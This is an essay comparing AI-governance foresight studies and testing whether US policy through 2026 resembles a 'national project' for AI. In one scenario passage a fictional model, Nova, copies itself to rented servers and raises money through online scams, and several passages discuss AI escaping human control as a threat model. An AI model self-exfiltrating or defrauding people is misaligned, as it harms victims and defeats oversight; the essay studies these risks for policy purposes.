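*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes five scenarios for the years to 2032, each with two endings. In the first, progress stalls; in the second, a few American companies dominate; in the third, governments cooperate; in the fourth, they compete; and in the fifth, AI research speeds itself up beyond anyone's control.

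The Centre for Future Generations constructed its scenarios using morphological analysis. In this method, researchers list the factors that could shape the future, give each a few possible values, combine the values in every way, and discard combinations that make no sense. The Centre began with 25 factors and kept nine that could change important decisions and did not follow from one another. They include reliable AI agents, powerful models that anyone can download, and a binding international agreement on AI safety. Each could happen or not, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations.

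The Centre then removed combinations that its researchers considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded combinations with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because the researchers thought governments would not compete so hard for smaller gains. The rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

Another rule excluded futures with no international agreement in which one developer leads all others by at least a year but the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. This removed 64 combinations, an eighth of the total. Sixteen combinations broke both rules, so the two rules together eliminated 176 and left 336. Further rules and extensive grouping reduced these to about ten.

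Much of the calculation depends on the researchers' judgement, although it looks mechanical. The second rule makes sense if the front-runner is American, because it would then be at least a year ahead of its Chinese rivals too. It is less clear where a Chinese front-runner would fit. The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because it considered them less useful to policymakers, though plausible. The number of scenarios of a given kind therefore doesn't show how likely that kind of future is, and the Centre deliberately assigned no probabilities.

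Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The Centre invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation, to keep commercial interests out. The comments changed some of the stories. In the first draft, the arms race led to open conflict, but some experts suggested that rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the Centre wrote both endings.

Existing governance arrangements played little part in generating the scenarios. Only one of the nine factors, the international agreement, is an arrangement for governing AI, and it does not exist. The original 25 factors included a company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety framework without the required safeguards. The Centre dropped this factor because it mainly affected other factors, such as the chance of a treaty.

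The institutions appear later, when the writers fill in the stories. In the cooperative scenario, Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates work between countries. The American testing centre asks a fictional company, FrontierAI, to delay a model, and the company agrees. In late 2027 the company discovers that its released model, Nova, has copied itself to rented servers and raised about $140,000, mostly through online scams. Governments then set up a Global AI Security Institute in London, based on the British one. In one of the two endings, dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031 that requires licences for the most advanced models. The IAEA expands to enforce it because there is little time to build a new body.

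Familiar institutions make the story easier to believe, and some details are realistic. For example, the American centre cannot order FrontierAI to do anything, so the delay depends on the company's consent. The story also illustrates reuse by making the IAEA, at present only an analogy for AI governance, the enforcer. None of this is evidence that the British institute or the IAEA will grow in this way, because their roles were chosen for the story.

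Comparing the story with later events can still show which steps need revision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than a year before the fictional Nova escapes. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel two months after the attack, much as the presidents in the story set up a hotline after their own incident. But in September 2026 the White House withheld new models from the British institute, which makes the institute's leading role in the story less convincing.

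In the scenario, a careful company called EthosAI also finds in 2029 that it can no longer meet its own safety framework, and asks governments to ban more capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, so a company's own framework now seems less likely to force such a decision. The appeal to governments has become more believable, because Anthropic called for a global pause in June 2026.

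### Four futures ranked by danger

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start from a much darker view. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and expect AI that far surpasses humans to escape control by default, probably causing human extinction. They describe four ways in which governments might respond:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them, perhaps for decades.
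- **US National Project:** the American government takes charge of AI development and races to gain a decisive advantage over other countries.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies stay in control and governments intervene little, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.

These futures come partly from other people's writing. The national project draws on essays by Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the sabotage scenario resembles a strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. Only Light-Touch starts mainly from existing arrangements.

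Barnett and Scher compare the scenarios by danger rather than likelihood, rating each one low, medium or high for loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and the lasting entrenchment of a harmful regime. The halt scores low for everything except entrenchment, where it scores medium because a body that controls the world's computing power could abuse that control. The national project scores high for everything except misuse. Light-Touch scores high for loss of control and misuse, and sabotage scores high for war.

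The ratings are their own judgements, and the preference for a halt depends heavily on how hard advanced AI is to control. A reader who thought developers could learn to control it within a few years would see much less reason to stop for decades. A reader who feared a world authority more than uncontrolled AI might reverse the order.

Precursors play a small part in Barnett and Scher's scenarios. For the national project, they list early steps that a government might take and remark that "some of this is already happening". For the halt, they ask which tasks existing institutions could perform and which would need new ones, but leave the answer to later research, in effect calling for a search for precursors.

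Foresight studies also predict that the world will move between scenarios. A national project that merged several AI companies would leave the government fewer developers to persuade if it later decided to halt AI development. Export controls could help the United States win an AI race or help countries enforce a halt. The same precursor can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, so assigning each precursor to a single scenario would be a mistake.

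### Twenty-nine experts and no scenarios

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked people about possible developments instead of writing stories about them. They used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi survey meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them rather than push experts towards agreement.

In April 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to a two-round survey. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in all, only three of whom worked in industry. In most surveys of this kind, participants see the earlier results and can revise their answers. Ojanen and colleagues instead gave only a general account of the first round, let new people join the second, and asked new questions about specific policies.

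In the first round, participants rated several developments from 1 to 5, once for how desirable they were and once for how probable. The averages included these:

| Possible development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI treaties or governing bodies by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance, such as panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
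| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach keeps up with more capable models | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Governments severely restrict ever larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the columns a desirability-probability gap, and it was widest for global governance and citizen participation. The two most probable developments in the table involve an office that the Commission had just set up and a law that the European Parliament had just passed. People may therefore find a development more probable once a precursor exists, but the differences are small and the panel was small too.

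In the second round, participants rated how important different forums could be for global cooperation. Technical standards bodies averaged highest, at 3.63, followed by a new scientific body at 3.42 and the network of testing institutes at 3.37. Broad cooperation through the UN came last, at 2.79. Participants were rating importance, not likelihood, so the UN's creation of its scientific panel fourteen months later does not contradict the results. With 19 respondents, a total of only five rating points separated the standards bodies from the network of institutes, so the order near the top means little.

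The clearest result was that 84% of participants rated enough money and staff for enforcers as somewhat or very important to keeping the AI Act useful as technology changed. Schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision, which the EU has promoted, ranked last. If the participants were right, a researcher tracking the AI Act should watch the AI Office's budget more closely than amendments to the text. In the same round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, although a panel with more people from companies might have viewed it more favourably.

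Ojanen and colleagues ask experts to rate existing institutions. The ratings give a scenario writer some idea of what informed Europeans considered feasible in 2024, but Ojanen and colleagues do not explicitly use precursors or say what any institution might develop into.

### What precursors do in each study

| Study | Generate scenarios? | Make them plausible? | Rank them? | Supply signposts? |
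|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff | No; dimensions and analogies do | Yes | Yes, by resemblance to each analogy | Partly; lists possible turning points without dates |
| Centre for Future Generations | No; combinations of nine factors do | Yes, through roles in the stories | No; assigns no probabilities | Not explicitly, but its factors have measurable definitions |
| Barnett and Scher | Only for Light-Touch | Yes, especially for the national project | No; ranks by danger | Partly; lists early steps but no formal signposts |
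| Ojanen and colleagues | No scenarios | No scenarios | No; experts rate existing institutions | No |

Researchers mostly settle on the futures first and bring in precursors afterwards, rather than building the futures from precursors. Three Horizons workshops follow a similar order, with participants imagining a new system before looking for examples of it. As a result, a precursor may fit none of the chosen futures. Compulsory private audits, for example, would probably count as a detail of Light-Touch in Barnett and Scher's scheme, even though they could become a system of their own.

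Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Barnett and Scher cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 work for the view that AI may soon exceed human abilities. Kokotajlo was also one of the Centre's twenty experts, and the Centre used projections from his group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Both studies therefore draw partly on Kokotajlo when they treat a race between the United States and China as a serious possibility.

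### Is the United States building a national project?

Barnett and Scher's national project is the easiest of their scenarios to check, because they described its likely first steps before most of the relevant events, in May 2025. They expected the government to help AI companies with security, fund computing infrastructure and stop advanced AI from spreading to rivals. Later, they thought, it might nationalise developers, set up its own project or form a partnership with companies, and then bring other developers under central control.

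The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. A project of that scale would cost about $150 billion a year in today's economy of roughly $30 trillion. The Centre for Future Generations sets a lower threshold. Its definition of an arms race requires both the American and Chinese governments to have launched big projects, which can mean investing more than $10 billion, nationalising companies or forming far-reaching partnerships with them.

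| Signpost | Situation in December 2026 | How well it separates a national project from Light-Touch |
|---|---|---|
| Government controls who receives new models | White House reviewed models before Britain's testers could have them | Moderately |
| Export controls on chips | In force, but Washington also approved some sales to China | Weakly |
| Public spending on the scale of Apollo | The federal testing centre has about $10 million, for testing only | Strongly, if spending reached that scale |
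| A central body directs development | A "Super Intelligence Force" has a head, but companies still decide what to train | Strongly, if the force could give them orders |
| Developers merge or come under state control | The leading companies remain separate and compete | Strongly |
| Leaders seek a decisive advantage | Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" but also proposed joint guardrails with China | Weakly |

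The force is the newest item and the hardest to interpret. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. His appointment suggests a concern with security and foreign rivals, which would fit a national project, but governments also need intelligence officials to investigate accidents and protect companies from spies.

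The force's name is weaker evidence than it sounds, since "super intelligence" is now the administration's usual term for AI. When Trump signed the White House accord five days earlier, he said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). If that is Clayton's job, the force may mainly supervise the companies' voluntary promises.

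Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) had already compared the mission's ambition to the Manhattan Project's and directed the Department of Energy to build a platform for training scientific AI models on federal data. The order is a better precursor than a title because the department runs laboratories and supercomputers. But the mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery, and private companies continued to develop the leading general-purpose models.

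Chip policy partly contradicts the scenario. A government determined to keep a decisive lead would have little reason to approve sales of advanced chips to its main rival. The rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies fits the scenario better. Both policies would make sense for a government that wanted to protect American companies and bargain over trade without running AI development itself.

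The evidence therefore fits a light-touch government that is becoming more interventionist on national security. Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario allows for this, since officials in it may help to secure AI models but leave company bosses or boards in charge. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart training in the autumn of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with central direction.

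This conclusion would change if the government gave the force a budget to train models or ordered a company to hand over model weights. It would also change if the government claimed computing power under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. Any of these would be much more informative than another appointment. If none has happened by the end of 2027, the announcement of the force should be treated as weak evidence of a national project.

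### Is AI too different for precedent to help?

Schiff raises this objection himself. European officials had worked on AI for years, but most were still surprised when ChatGPT made generative AI popular in late 2022. He suggests that precedent may be less useful for AI than for any other technology. The Centre for Future Generations has similar doubts about historical analogies, because AI is changing quickly and may speed up its own development.

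The objection weakens analogies more than precursors. Aviation regulators have never dealt with an aircraft that learns new abilities after certification, so their success may not carry over to AI. A state law on frontier developers already applies to AI, and its problems show up in practice. Technical change can still make a precursor outdated, as it may with thresholds based on training computation, but researchers can observe this as it happens.

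The surprise of 2022 was also mainly technological. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers kept the Act and added rules for general-purpose models. Someone who had identified the draft as a precursor of Europe's later AI rules would have been right, but would have missed the rules that now matter most to frontier developers. Schiff notes that governments reacted fairly quickly by changing the Act, opening testing institutes and supporting new standards.

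Some lessons from older fields depend more on people than on technology. For example, as long as people audit AI companies, they will probably feel the same pressure to please a paying client that the pollution auditors in Gujarat felt.

Past cases are a much less reliable guide to when a governance arrangement will spread than to what could go wrong with it. Company safety frameworks became law in two years, far faster than Hesse's data protection model spread across Europe. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, even two years may be too long an estimate.

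### Can naming a precursor bring it about?

A researcher who calls something a precursor may help it succeed. Investors, officials and campaigners prefer to support what they think will win, and a published scenario can give them a reason to think it will. People with an interest in the outcome already use such labels, as Amodei did with "prototype" and Governor Newsom did with "blueprint".

Ojanen and colleagues argue that talk of a race to superintelligence makes strict rules look like a way of losing, so people stop considering policies they would otherwise want. Barnett and Scher think that other countries would see an American "Manhattan Project for AI" as a threat, and that China might respond by joining the race or threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher still devote a long chapter to the idea, on the grounds that influential people already promote it and that some of their research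 could make it slightly safer or help a government abandon it.

This reply is reasonable when an idea is already famous. One more analysis of a White House force will hardly change its prospects. An obscure contract or small pilot scheme is different because attention could bring it money or imitators. Attention can also bring opponents, and Barnett and Scher plainly hope it will. A researcher usually can't know which effect will be larger.

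People commission foresight to help them make decisions, so influence is not a fault in itself. The harder problem is judging the forecast afterwards. If a researcher predicts that other states will copy the Illinois audit law, and legislators cite the prediction when they vote for copies, it may have come true because people believed it. Readers could then learn little from its success about whether the researcher had interpreted the early evidence well.

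Researchers can limit the damage by describing rival futures in equal detail and by saying in advance what would count against the one they favour. They can also record whether later adopters mention their work. Rating desirability and probability separately, as in the Policy Delphi, makes it harder to present a hope as a forecast. If researchers kept quiet, companies and politicians would still name the precursors that suit them.
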